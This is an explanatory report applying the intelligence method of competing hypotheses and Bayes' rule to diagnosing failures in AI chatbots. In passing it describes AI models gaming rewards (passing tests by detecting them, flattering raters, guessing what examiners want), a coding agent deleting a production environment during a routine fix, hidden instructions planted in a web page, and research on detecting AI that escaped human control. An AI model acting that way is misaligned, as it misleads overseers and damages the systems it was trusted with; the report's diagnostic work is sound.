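# Analysis of competing hypotheses applied to explaining AI failures

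## What the method is and how a chatbot is built

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is an eight-step procedure for choosing among rival explanations of the same facts. Richards Heuer, an officer of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), developed it for intelligence analysts. The analyst first lists every reasonable explanation, then compares each piece of evidence with all of them and tries to rule explanations out. ACH suits any inquiry in which different causes could produce the same evidence, as is often true of failures in AI language models.

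A shop's customer-service chatbot might begin promising refunds the shop does not give for any of several reasons. The shop's written instructions to the chatbot may contain an outdated line. The model may have learned from thousands of web pages on which other shops do give such refunds. Its makers may have rewarded replies that pleased people during training, and people like being promised refunds. Or an engineer may have changed the software the night before and cut off the end of the policy document. The customer reads the same sentence in every case. A faulty language model also usually keeps producing fluent text, whereas a broken program often crashes or logs an error. The right repair depends on the cause. Someone can rewrite an instruction in a minute, but undoing a habit from training may mean training the model again.

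According to *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), most intelligence analysts pick the answer that intuition favours, check whether the available information supports it, and stop looking if it does. Decision analysts call this satisficing. The check is weak because most of the information would also have supported rival answers, which the analyst never considered.

### Where the procedure comes from

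Heuer spent 24 years in CIA operations before moving to analysis in 1975. *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, a CIA memorial article by former CIA analyst James Bruce, traces ACH to the case of Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected to the United States. From the mid-1960s, CIA officers argued for a decade over whether Nosenko was genuine or the KGB had sent him to mislead them. Heuer read the thousand-page case against Nosenko and found it persuasive, but later read the case for him and found it better. Both rested on evidence, and one had to be wrong. Heuer concluded that each side had written a lawyer's brief, choosing the evidence that suited it, and that they needed a better method rather than more argument.

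Accounts differ on when ACH was developed. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic* (Pope and Jøsang, 2005) dates it to the mid- to late 1970s, while Bruce writes that its first striking success followed a CIA course on deception that grew out of a 1984 conference. A graduate of that course used ACH to show that Libya had fooled American analysts into believing that an accidental fire at its Rabta plant had destroyed its chemical-weapons capability. Heuer made the procedure public in 1999 in a book of articles he had written between 1978 and 1986. ACH became a core technique of American intelligence analysis after the failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons.

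### The eight steps

The book's eighth chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, sets out the procedure in this order:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably in a group whose members have different backgrounds, since people are poor at thinking of every possibility alone. More than about seven become unmanageable.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments. This includes the analyst's own assumptions, and also things that ought to be there and are missing.
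3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and judge how well each item of evidence fits each hypothesis.
4. Refine the matrix. Reword, add or merge hypotheses, and take out evidence that does not help to tell them apart, keeping a separate record of it.
5. Draw tentative conclusions about how likely each hypothesis is, by trying to disprove hypotheses rather than prove them.
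6. Find the few items on which the conclusion hangs, and ask what would follow if they were wrong, misleading or open to another reading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the rejected ones and the reasons for rejecting them.
8. Name in advance the future observations that would change the conclusion.

Steps 1 and 2 depend on distinguishing unproven hypotheses, which nobody has found evidence for, from disproved ones, which there is positive evidence against. Heuer advises analysts to drop only the disproved ones. His example is India's 1998 nuclear test. American intelligence had reported no sign that India would test soon, but analysts should not have expected to see any if India was hiding its preparations. A lack of evidence counts against a hypothesis only when the hypothesis, if true, would have produced evidence that someone was in a position to notice. Similarly,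 a company's report that it found no sign of a fault in its chatbot is strong evidence against a fault if engineers kept logs that would have recorded it, but weak evidence otherwise.

Step 7 addresses a different problem. By Heuer's estimate, an analyst who calls a conclusion "probably true" may mean anything from a 55 to an 85 per cent chance, so a reader who has to act on it needs to know what else might be true.

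### The matrix and diagnosticity

Heuer considers step 3 perhaps the most important and the most different from what people ordinarily do. He illustrates it with the question of whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Lecture slides from Stony Brook University give the wording of his three hypotheses. Heuer invented the evidence and the judgements for the example. Three rows from the example show how the matrix works, with a plus for evidence that fits a hypothesis and a minus for evidence that does not.

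| Evidence | H1: Iraq will not retaliate | H2: Iraq will sponsor minor terrorist actions | H3: Iraq is planning a major terrorist attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: Saddam Hussein's public statement on retaliation | + | + | + |
| E4: More frequent or longer radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents | − | + | + |
| E6: The assumption that failing to retaliate would cost Saddam too much face | −− | + | + |

Saddam's statement doesn't help the analyst choose between the three hypotheses. He might promise restraint and then strike, or threaten and do nothing, so it fits all of them equally. The radio broadcasts are more useful, because Iraq would be more likely to send them if it were preparing something. The double minus marks the strongest argument against H1, but it rests on an assumption about Saddam's pride, which the analyst should question in step 6. None of the three rows helps distinguish H2 from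 H3.

Heuer uses the word "diagnosticity" for how strongly a piece of evidence separates the hypotheses. Evidence that fits all of them equally has no diagnosticity. He compares it to a fever, which tells a doctor that the patient is ill but hardly helps to decide which illness it is. Pope and Jøsang repeat an example from Frank Stech and Christopher Elässer of the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation, in which inspectors detect krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country. Krypton is associated with uranium enrichment, so an analyst with enrichment in mind takes the gas as strong support. But engineers also use krypton to find leaks in pipelines, and an oil-producing country has many pipelines.

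This is why the analyst works across the rows first. Someone who takes one hypothesis at a time and asks what supports it would give enrichment a plus for the krypton and move on. An analyst working across the row also has to ask how often krypton would turn up in a country with no enrichment programme. Heuer allows the analyst to write a probability in each cell instead of a plus or minus. The ratio of two probabilities in the same row, called the likelihood ratio, then measures how diagnostic the evidence is between those two hypotheses.

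In step 5 the analyst reads down the columns for the first time, paying most attention to the minuses. No amount of consistent evidence can prove a hypothesis, because the same evidence may also fit another one. But a single item that plainly contradicts a hypothesis may be enough to reject it. The hypothesis with the fewest minuses is therefore probably the most likely. Heuer calls this a rough ranking because some evidence matters more than other evidence.

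Careless marking can also spoil the ranking. *Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis* (Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues, 2005) gives a complete matrix for an invented case, with five hypotheses about whether and where terrorists would attack Iran's oil industry. "Terrorists will bomb the pipelines" gets two minuses, the fewest of the five, and "terrorists will not launch an attack" gets seven, one for every item of evidence. But one of those items is the daily output of the refinery at Abadan, which is the same whether or not anyone means to attack it, so it cannot count against the hypothesis of no attack. The minus appears to mean "does not support", whereas Heuer's scheme reserves it for "is inconsistent with" and has a separate mark for irrelevant evidence. A hypothesis that nothing happened will lose every time if evidence is marked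 this way.

Heuer wanted the analyst, not the matrix, to decide. The matrix is a record that a critic can go through cell by cell to find where they disagree with the analyst. He promised a sound process and better odds of reaching the right answer, but did not guarantee it. Experiments are needed to test whether the method does improve the odds.

### How a chatbot is built

Applying ACH to a chatbot requires some idea of what can go wrong inside one. A chatbot is built around a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability that each word or word-fragment in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. Because the choice is partly random, the same question can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next, so a single bad reply is weak evidence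 of anything.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A large model has many billions of them, and its makers set them in roughly three stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous amount of text from web pages, books and computer code, repeatedly predicting what comes next. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the text that actually came next more probable. The model gets most of its knowledge and command of language from this stage, along with many of the errors and habits of the people who wrote the text. A pretrained model continues text well but is a poor assistant, because it may follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would.

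Supervised fine-tuning trains the model for conversation. The makers assemble a much smaller collection of example exchanges with good replies, written by people or other models, and use the same kind of adjustment to train the model to reproduce those replies. If the examples share a quirk, such as an apology at the start of every reply, the model is likely to acquire it.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task instead of copying a given reply. Something scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. The score, or reward, may come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests, or from a second model trained to predict which of two replies people will prefer. Problems arise when behavior the makers didn't intend earns a high reward. For example, people may prefer flattery to accuracy, and a program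 can pass its tests by detecting them rather than by doing the job.

The makers then release a snapshot, a fixed and dated version of the weights that conversations with users do not alter. If a chatbot's behaviour changes overnight while the snapshot stays the same, the cause must be a change in what surrounds the weights or in what users are asking.

A chatbot consists of more than its weights. The operator, meaning the company that offers the chatbot, usually writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A harness, the program around the model, supplies those instructions along with the earlier conversation, any stored memory, and tools such as a search engine or a command line. Someone also has to run the model on computers, which engineers call serving. A large model may need several specialised chips working together, and the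 same snapshot may run on more than one type of chip. Engineers often round the weights to save memory, process many users' requests at once, and choose settings such as how randomly the model picks words or how long it may reason before it replies. An error in any of these parts can cause bad output even when the weights are sound.

### Four families of explanation

Engineers who investigate failures usually follow such a chain backwards. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, describes its analysis of AI failures as working back from the incident through the model's behaviour, the data pipelines, the software and the conditions of use. For a language model, the parts give four families of explanation:

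- A prompt explanation puts the failure down to text that the model received at run time, including the system prompt. The shop's instructions still contained the old refund policy.
- A data explanation puts it down to examples in the training, whether in pretraining or in fine-tuning. The model had seen countless shops promise refunds.
- A reward explanation puts it down to what scored highly in reinforcement learning. Generous answers had earned better marks than correct ones.
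- A deployment explanation puts it down to the software, settings or hardware that run the model, with the weights unchanged. A bug cut the policy document short.

Under both data and reward explanations, the fault is in the weights, so the two are hard to tell apart from outside. The harness could fall under either prompt or deployment because it is software that assembles text. A workable rule is to classify a failure by what someone would have to fix. Badly worded instructions belong to the prompt family, and code that loses or garbles good instructions belongs to deployment.

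The families can also combine, as when a bug removes the one instruction that had been suppressing a habit learned in training. Heuer's procedure gives little help with such combinations. Pope and Jøsang's mathematical version of ACH requires exactly one hypothesis to be true, and *Analytic Abduction* (2026), a paper on how people and AI systems can reason together about causes, points out that ACH leaves analysts to judge unaided how explanations interact. An investigator who suspects a combination can add it as a separate column.

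Published investigations of AI failures do not seem to use Heuer's matrix by name. The engineers who wrote the public post-mortems discussed in later sections reasoned in their own ways, and this report reconstructs their findings as hypotheses and evidence. Perhaps the closest published work is *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which studies how outsiders might detect AI systems that have slipped human control. It borrows a different tool from intelligence work, the Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis, a framework for profiling attackers, and describes its own frameworks as exploratory, with no confirmed incident to test them on. It also recounts a December 2025 outage in which a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, given a routine bug fix, deleted the production environment in order to rebuild it and put a service out of action for 13 hours. The paper concludes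 that the system was working as designed. That may be so, but the facts in its account would also fit instructions that failed to rule out deletion, a harness that gave the agent permissions it should never have had, or training that rewarded finishing the task by the quickest route.

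## Listing the possible causes of an AI failure

Listing the hypotheses, the first step of ACH, limits every later step because the matrix ranks only the explanations on the list. Suppose a software fault cut off the end of the shop's refund policy, but the analyst lists only the prompt and the training as possible causes. One of those two will end up with the fewest minuses, and nothing in the matrix will show that the real cause is missing.

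In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer therefore advises a group to collect every possibility, however remote, before anyone considers how likely each one is. He also advises listing more hypotheses when uncertainty is high or much depends on the answer.

### How much people leave out

As evidence that people overlook hypotheses, Heuer cites a three-year research programme at the University of Oklahoma, which Gettys, Manning and colleagues (1980) summarised in *Hypothesis Generation*. In an early experiment, they gave people a few facts and asked what might explain them. The researchers thought a decent list should include at least the three explanations they considered most plausible. Only 19.9% of the subjects thought of all three, half thought of at least two, and 92% at least one.

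The researchers chose those three using their own judgement, but a study of car faults got a similar result by counting. Mehle (1980), in *Hypothesis generation in an automobile malfunction inference task*, gave written descriptions of faulty cars to professional mechanics and to students who knew something about cars. The mechanics named 3.36 possible causes per fault on average and the students 3.43. Pooling everyone's answers and removing the illogical ones left 17.8 causes per fault, so each person had found about a fifth of them. Some of the 17.8 were probably far-fetched, and a good mechanic might leave those out on purpose, but that doesn't explain the subjects' overconfidence. Mehle asked how likely it was that their own lists contained the real cause, and the probabilities their answers implied for the pooled causes added up to 5.04, when the total cannot exceed 1.

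The Oklahoma experiments also suggest why people stop early. People seem to search memory with two or three of the facts rather than all of them, and they mostly look for new hypotheses when fresh evidence contradicts the ones they already hold, so an investigator whose first explanation fits has little reason to keep looking. Working in groups helps somewhat. When participants guessed a student's major from the courses taken, the chance that a list included the right answer was 33.5% for individuals and 42.7% for groups of four. Showing people examples of what they had left out also made them less overconfident, which is a reason to start with a prepared checklist.

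However, a checklist has its own dangers. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated one in 1978 with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. *Fault Trees* reports the experiment, and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes it again with the main figures. The tree showed why a car might not start, with branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, mischief and "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips each branch accounted for. Some saw the full tree, and others saw one without three of the named branches. The instructions warned everyone that the chart probably didn't cover every possibility. Anyone who noticed the gap should have moved the missing branches' share into "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the test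 with mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have become | What they gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

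The missing share went mostly to the remaining branches. Students who saw the first shortened tree blamed the battery for 43.2% of failures, against 26.4% on the full tree, though they had no new evidence about batteries. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start at all. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share into "other", while students with the same tree moved about 16%. But the mechanics still left more than half of the missing share out of "other", and only 13 of them saw the full tree and 16 the short one.

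Psychologists have disagreed about the reason. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: the missing causes do not come to mind, people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they trust the tree to be reasonably complete. The third would make the error partly sensible, but it fits poorly with the printed warning. An investigator filling in a company's standard incident form faces much the same danger whichever explanation is right.

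### Splitting the four families

Such forms already exist for language models. *AutoTrainess* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents train other models. In the evaluation step, the agent must note whether each main type of failure looks like a problem with the data, the training, or the inference or template (how the software runs the model and formats its input). These categories are close to the data, reward and deployment families, but the form has no place for a faulty test. The agent must also save 15 random examples with their expected answers, so someone could spot an error in those answers, but the form does not prompt anyone to look.

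The four families are also too broad to test directly. An engineer cannot undo "deployment", but can restore yesterday's settings. Splitting the families until each entry names something that a person could change and run again gives seven:

- User's text: something the user typed, or a document or web page the model read for the user, led it astray.
- System prompt: the operator's instructions are wrong, outdated or badly worded.
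- Harness: the program around the model loses, garbles or wrongly adds text, or mishandles a tool.
- Settings: the operator changed the effort setting (how long the model may reason) or the sampling settings (how randomly it picks words).
- Serving bug: a fault in the computers or code that run the model corrupts its output.
- Changed weights through data: a new snapshot learned the behaviour from training examples.
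- Changed weights through reward: a new snapshot learned the behaviour because it scored well in reinforcement learning.

The middle three entries all belong to the deployment family. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a branch of the fault tree more important when it was split in two. Listing deployment as three entries may therefore make it seem more likely than listing it as one. An analyst can reduce this bias by first judging how likely the family is as a whole, then dividing that likelihood among its entries.

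### Entries that investigators tend to forget

All seven entries assume that the model's output became worse and that one thing made it worse. Either assumption may be false.

Perhaps only the number of complaints changed, since it depends on public attention as well as on failures. A widely shared post about bad refunds could lead hundreds of customers to report mistakes they would once have ignored. Public fear of other hazards often changes in this way. Slovic and colleagues report that purchases of earthquake insurance jump after a quake and then fall steadily as memories fade. They also found a correlation of about 0.70 between people's estimates of how often various causes kill and the number of deaths from those causes reported in newspapers. The link remained after they allowed for the true death rates, though they note that people's concerns may influence what newspapers print, rather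 than the reverse.

The users may also have changed. If the shop opens in a second country, its chatbot will receive questions about laws it never handled well, and its overall error rate will rise even though it answers the old questions as it did before.

The test may also be wrong. Developers usually learn of failures from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an automatic marking scheme that can contain errors. In November 2026 the chip company NVIDIA released AutoFA, an open-source toolkit for finding out why models fail benchmark questions. *AutoFA Asks Why Models Fail. Several Answers Involve Studying for the Test* (2026) summarizes the announcement on Barlark, a website that an AI model writes. AutoFA first sorts failures into a fixed set of categories. A coding agent then reads the records of the failed attempts, guesses at recurring mechanisms, and writes a small program to detect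 each one. Using these finer categories, AutoFA traced 11% of the failures on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, to errors in the reference answers. Defects in the task or the grader accounted for 8% of failures across four visual benchmarks.

These figures are estimates, because the sorting is imperfect. Reviewers found that AutoFA's descriptions matched what the model had done in 78 to 90% of cases. The figures are also shares of the failures, not of the questions, so they should grow as models improve. If 3 of 100 reference answers are wrong, those errors account for about a tenth of the failures of a model that fails 30 questions, and half the failures of a model that fails 6.

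It can be hard to tell whether the task or the model is at fault. In one coding task that Barlark describes, the model GLM-5.3 had to let a scripting language change a single character in a piece of text. It assumed, without being told, that users could not count positions from the end, and it failed a hidden test of that feature. Another model, Kimi K3, made the same assumption. The article treats this as a bad habit of inventing rules, which may be right, but the two models might also have agreed because the request was unclear. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang list ambiguous specifications among the defects that make a capable agent appear to fail, along with broken environments and flaky tests, which pass or fail at random. They warn that developers who use such failures in reinforcement learning will corrupt what the model learns. A faulty test can therefore distort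 the reward and cause failures in the next snapshot of the model.

Finally, two causes may have acted together, in which case they belong in one entry. On 20 July 1999 fire broke out in the engine room of the cargo ship Nanticoke, after fuel leaked from a filter and met a hot surface on a generator. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a chapter of a handbook on accident investigation, treats the leak and the hot surface as each necessary for the fire and together sufficient, so it would be a mistake to list them as competing causes. The investigators did have competing candidates for the hot surface, which was probably either an exposed exhaust manifold or a metal tap on the cylinder head. In an AI failure, a lost instruction and the habit it had been suppressing likewise share one entry, while two bugs that could each have dropped the instruction compete and get separate entries.

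### What each entry predicts

For the second step, Heuer advises asking, for each hypothesis, what one should expect to see or not see if it were true. The table gives the answers for the eleven entries. "Survives" means that the failure keeps happening at about the same rate over many attempts. The last three columns assume that the investigator changes only one thing.

| Entry | Onset | Who is affected | Reworded prompt | Old snapshot | Another server |
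|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's text | No fixed date | People who send such text | Usually stops | Either | Survives |
| System prompt | Sudden, at an edit | Everyone using that product | Stops once the faulty line goes | Either | Survives |
| Harness | Sudden, at a software update | Users of that version | Usually survives | Usually survives | Survives |
| Settings | Sudden, at the change | Everyone on those settings | Usually survives | Usually survives | Survives |
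| Serving bug | Sudden, or growing as faulty machines take more traffic | A scattered share of requests | Usually survives | Survives on the faulty machines | Stops |
| Changed weights through data | Sudden, at a new snapshot | Everyone on that snapshot, in any product | Survives, often weaker | Stops | Survives |
| Changed weights through reward | Sudden, at a new snapshot | Everyone on that snapshot, in any product | Survives, often weaker | Stops | Survives |
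| Only complaints rose | Sudden in complaints, none in measured failures | People who heard about the problem | Old failure rate | Old failure rate | Old failure rate |
| Users changed | Gradual, or sudden after a launch | New users or new kinds of task | Usually survives | Usually survives | Survives |
| Test or grader wrong | From the first run, or when someone edits the test | Scores only | Survives | Survives | Survives |
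| Two causes together | When the second cause arrives | People exposed to both | Stops if the prompt is one cause | Stops if the weights are one cause | Stops if the server is one cause |

The date a failure began is a weak clue to its cause, because most of the listed causes can start suddenly and companies often release a new snapshot, system prompt and software version on the same day. Switching to another server rarely changes anything, but if the failure stops there, a serving bug becomes by far the most likely explanation. Testing an old snapshot is informative only if the investigator runs it with the current prompt, harness and settings, because restoring last month's whole product would reverse several possible causes at once. Even then, the test can only identify recent changes as the cause, since a habit that entered the weights years ago will also be in last month's snapshot.

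If the cause is a harness fault, changed settings, changed users or a faulty test, the failure will usually survive the changes in the last three columns, so an investigator needs other checks to tell these causes apart. The investigator can test the first two by restoring the old harness and the old settings, one at a time. To test whether users changed, the investigator can run saved old requests through today's system. If the answers are as good as before, the new requests are probably the cause. To check for a faulty test, someone can mark the disputed answers by hand.

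The two rows for changed weights are identical. Heuer recommends considering whether to combine hypotheses when little or no evidence separates them, and eleven entries exceed his limit of about seven. For a first pass, the analyst might combine the two kinds of changed weights, the three deployment entries, and rising complaints with changing users, since the model behaves as it always did in both of those last two cases. That leaves seven hypotheses, and the analyst can later split any combined one that the evidence doesn't rule out. Investigators can also ask a language model for more possible causes, although *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that every model it tested had difficulty identifying the step at which an agent's run went wrong.

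### Trigger and disposition

Some causes on the list answer different questions and should not compete. Suppose a customer tells a shop's chatbot that an employee has already approved a refund, and the chatbot agrees. The customer's claim was the trigger, which set off the failure in that conversation. Training that rewarded agreeable replies may have given the model its disposition, the tendency to fail whenever such a trigger appears. Both explanations can be true. An analyst who puts them in the same matrix may treat evidence for the trigger as evidence against the training. For example, if the failure stops when the customer's claim is removed, the analyst may count that against the training explanation.

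The Nanticoke fire had the same structure. An earlier modification had removed the grooves that helped a copper gasket seal the fuel filter. The ship carried no spare gasket, so an engineer had to reuse the old one. These conditions made a leak likely, and cleaning the filter that afternoon triggered it. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* uses the fire to illustrate a charting method that records both events and conditions. The method's developers later decided to leave conditions out, arguing that they stay the same until some action changes them. That would be a poor choice for language models, because users will always supply new triggers and the developer often has to repair the model's disposition.

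It helps to begin by choosing the comparison to explain. To explain why one conversation went wrong when most others did not, the analyst looks for a trigger and can test each candidate by altering the text and sampling again. Explaining why one model fails when other models given the same text do not means looking for a disposition, which the analyst can test by keeping the text and changing the model. Each comparison needs its own matrix. A factor may explain one comparison but not another. For example, a system prompt that is the same in every conversation cannot explain why only one of them failed, but it may explain why one shop's chatbot fails more than another shop's chatbot built on the same model.

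One AutoFA example shows both a trigger and a disposition. A CharXiv question asked which line on a chart stayed above the others, though none did. The model read the chart correctly, but reasoned that benchmark questions usually expect a line as the answer, and named the yellow one in all three attempts. The question was the trigger, and the disposition was a habit of guessing what the examiner wants, which accounted for 21% of the CharXiv failures. Neither label explains how the model acquired the habit. Barlark notes that NVIDIA so far only has plans to trace failures back to the training data and rewards behind them.

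The 2025 paper *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, divides causes differently. Its system factors, such as dangerous material in the training data, mostly concern disposition. Its contextual factors, such as a web page with hidden instructions for the agent, are mostly triggers. Its third type, cognitive errors, covers mistakes within the run, such as misunderstanding a request. Cognitive errors are useful for describing the step that went wrong, but they don't compete with the other two types as explanations, because either type could have caused the error. Broad labels like these can also cover almost every failure. When AutoFA used only its fixed categories on BabyVision, another visual benchmark, it put 89% of the failures under "observation failure". This established that the model had misread the pictures, but not whether the prompt,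 the training or the software was to blame.

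## Scoring evidence by how well it separates the causes

After filling in the matrix, the analyst ranks the causes. Heuer does this by counting minuses. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, can also produce a ranking, using a number in each cell. This takes more work, but it also shows when an analyst can trust the simple count.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds form of the rule compares two hypotheses at a time. Let W and S be two hypotheses, such as changed weights and a serving fault, and let E be a piece of evidence:

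Pr(W | E) ÷ Pr(S | E) = (Pr(W) ÷ Pr(S)) × (Pr(E | W) ÷ Pr(E | S))

Pr means "the probability of", and the vertical bar means "given". The first bracket on the right is the prior odds, or how many times as probable W was as S before the evidence came in. The second is the likelihood ratio, or how many times as probable E is under W as under S. The left side is the posterior odds, which take the evidence into account. If W and S start out equally probable and E is 18 times as probable under W as under S, the posterior odds are 18 to 1 in favour of W.

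Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 does not change the odds. *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013), which applies the rule to DNA profiles, calls such evidence "completely non-informative". This is what Heuer means by evidence without diagnosticity.

To combine several pieces of evidence, the analyst multiplies their ratios. This is valid only if the items are conditionally independent, meaning that if someone already knew which hypothesis was true, learning one item would not help them predict another. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (2013), on the scoring in an early medical-diagnosis program, notes that the logarithms of the ratios can be summed instead. The American philosopher Charles Peirce noticed this in 1878 and called the logarithm the "weight of evidence". Alan Turing later discovered the same property independently.

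### An invented release

The following example is invented, including all its numbers. A shop releases a new version of its chatbot, with a new system prompt, a new snapshot and a new server set-up, and customers start complaining about false promises of refunds. The investigator considers four hypotheses and gives each a 25% chance at the start:

- P: the new prompt causes the failure.
- W: the new weights cause it.
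- S: the new serving set-up causes it.
- N: nothing changed. The bot always did this, and people have only now noticed.

The investigator then collects four pieces of evidence, changing one thing in each test. In the table, the first number in each cell is the probability of that row's evidence if the hypothesis is true. The percentage after it is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence in that row and the rows above it.

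| Evidence | P | W | S | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints rose | 0.9 → 27% | 0.9 → 27% | 0.9 → 27% | 0.6 → 18% |
| Failure persists with the old prompt restored | 0.05 → 2% | 0.9 → 37% | 0.9 → 37% | 0.9 → 24% |
| Failure absent on the old snapshot | 0.1 → 0.4% | 0.9 → 61% | 0.5 → 34% | 0.1 → 5% |
| Failure equal across servers | 0.9 → 0.6% | 0.9 → 90% | 0.05 → 3% | 0.9 → 7% |

For each row, the investigator multiplies each hypothesis's current probability by its new likelihood, then divides by the total so that the four results add up to 100%. In the first row, this gives 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 for P, W and S, and 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 for N. The total is 0.825, so the new probability of P, W and S is 0.225 / 0.825, or 27% each.

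Most of the likelihoods follow from what each hypothesis predicts. If the prompt caused the failure, restoring the old prompt should nearly always stop it, so the likelihood that the failure persists is only 0.05 under P. The third row gives S a likelihood of 0.5 because the old snapshot may run on different machines from the new one, in which case the failure could disappear even though the weights didn't cause it.

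The complaints hardly help separate the causes. They are equally probable under P, W and S, and only one and a half times as probable under those three as under N, since a publicised release can attract complaints about old faults. Leaving them out lowers the final probability of W only from 90% to 87%. The complaints were a good reason to start an investigation, but almost all the evidence that identified the cause came from the three tests.

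The 90% also does not show whether training data or reward produced the bad weights, because both predict the same four results. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2016) works through the equivalent problem in a criminal trial, where "guilty" may cover several different stories. Moving prior weight between stories that predict the evidence equally well does not change the likelihood ratio. Here, the results do not change the investigator's initial odds between data and reward. An investigator who began by thinking them equally likely ends with 45% for each, and one who began by thinking data four times as likely ends with 72% for data and 18% for reward.

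### When counting minuses goes wrong

Under Bayes' rule, the hypothesis with the fewest minuses is the most probable if every minus stands for the same low likelihood, every plus stands for the same high one, the items of evidence are independent, and all the hypotheses start out equally probable. Each extra minus then multiplies a hypothesis's probability by the same small factor. Counting minuses can pick the wrong hypothesis when one of these conditions fails.

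If the investigator in the invented case gives a minus to every likelihood below 0.5, P gets two minuses, S and N get one each, and W gets none, so W is also the best explanation by this count. But after three items neither W nor S had a minus, although W was nearly twice as probable as S. This happened because likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.5 were both scored as pluses. A stricter investigator might also give N a minus for the complaints. N and P would then tie on two minuses, although N is 12 times as probable as P at the end.

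Marking cells one at a time can hide the best evidence. A finding might have a probability of 0.2 under W and 0.002 under each of the other three hypotheses. It is improbable under all four, so a careful analyst might enter four minuses and then delete the row at Heuer's fourth step because it doesn't seem to separate the hypotheses. But it favours W over each of the others by 100 to 1. Valtorta and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the marks with probabilities. In their invented case about Iranian oil, one item has a probability of 0.7 if terrorists break the pipeline and 0.01 if they do not. Finding it multiplies the odds of a broken pipeline by 70, while failing to find it cuts them to about a third, and a single plus or minus cannot record both effects.

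Counting repeated reports separately can also distort the result. Suppose one customer says that the bot was already promising refunds before the release. The claim appears in a support ticket, a social media post, a news story and two internal emails, and the investigator enters all five as separate rows. Each counts against P, W and S, which all blame the release. N now has the fewest minuses and wins because of one person's memory. Heuer warns in *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, another chapter of his book, that several related reports may be no more informative than a single one.

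Bayes' rule also gives the wrong answer if the investigator makes the same mistake. Suppose such a claim has a probability of 0.6 if the fault is old and 0.2 otherwise, since people misremember. Entering it once lowers the probability of W from 90% to 79%. Entering it five times, as if the reports were independent, lowers W to 5% and raises N to 95%. Counting would also have ranked the causes wrongly, but it would not have given the wrong cause such a high probability.

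The count leaves out base rates, meaning how common each cause was before anyone looked at the evidence. Suppose that of the shop's last 20 investigations, 9 traced the trouble to the prompt, 1 to the weights and 5 to serving, while 5 found that nothing had changed. Starting from those proportions, the first three items put S at 66% and W at 24%. The server comparison then moves W ahead, but only to 63%. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, point out that ACH will depart from Bayes' rule when the starting probabilities are far from equal. In their experiment, which the next section describes, 3 of the 25 analysts told to use ACH took account of the base rates, compared with 13 of the 25 left to their own methods.

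*Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (Niemoczynski, 2025), an article in the CIA's journal, proposes scoring how well each hypothesis fits each piece of evidence from 1 to 5 and adding up the scores, instead of counting refuting items or using probabilities. In an invented example, there are tremors in India and construction at a nuclear test site, but no trace of radioactive isotopes. Counting refuting items favours natural earthquakes, which have two against them, while secret testing and "no testing" have three each. The fit scores favour secret testing, with 20 points to 15 for earthquakes and 11 for no testing.

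Niemoczynski argues that ACH misuses the philosopher Karl Popper's idea of falsification, because a theory doesn't become likely by surviving attempts to refute it. This is a fair criticism of treating a low count as proof, but his replacement keeps most of the faults of counting. Three of his six items (the signals, the region's history of earthquakes, and the geologists' opinion that the signals are ambiguous) concern the same tremors, so his method scores the tremors three times. Two of the hypotheses, natural earthquakes and no testing, can also both be true, so they shouldn't be competing. And the fit scores, like the minuses, leave out how likely India was to test before considering the evidence.

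### Choosing the next test

The same table of likelihoods can help the investigator decide what to do next. The usual measure is expected information gain. It starts from entropy, written H, which measures how uncertain someone is about which hypothesis is true:

H = −(sum over the hypotheses of p × log₂ p)

Here p is the current probability of each hypothesis, and log₂ is the logarithm to base 2, so entropy is measured in bits. Four equally likely hypotheses give 2 bits, two give 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. The expected information gain of a test is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the test, with each possible result weighted by its probability. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, traces the idea to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley.

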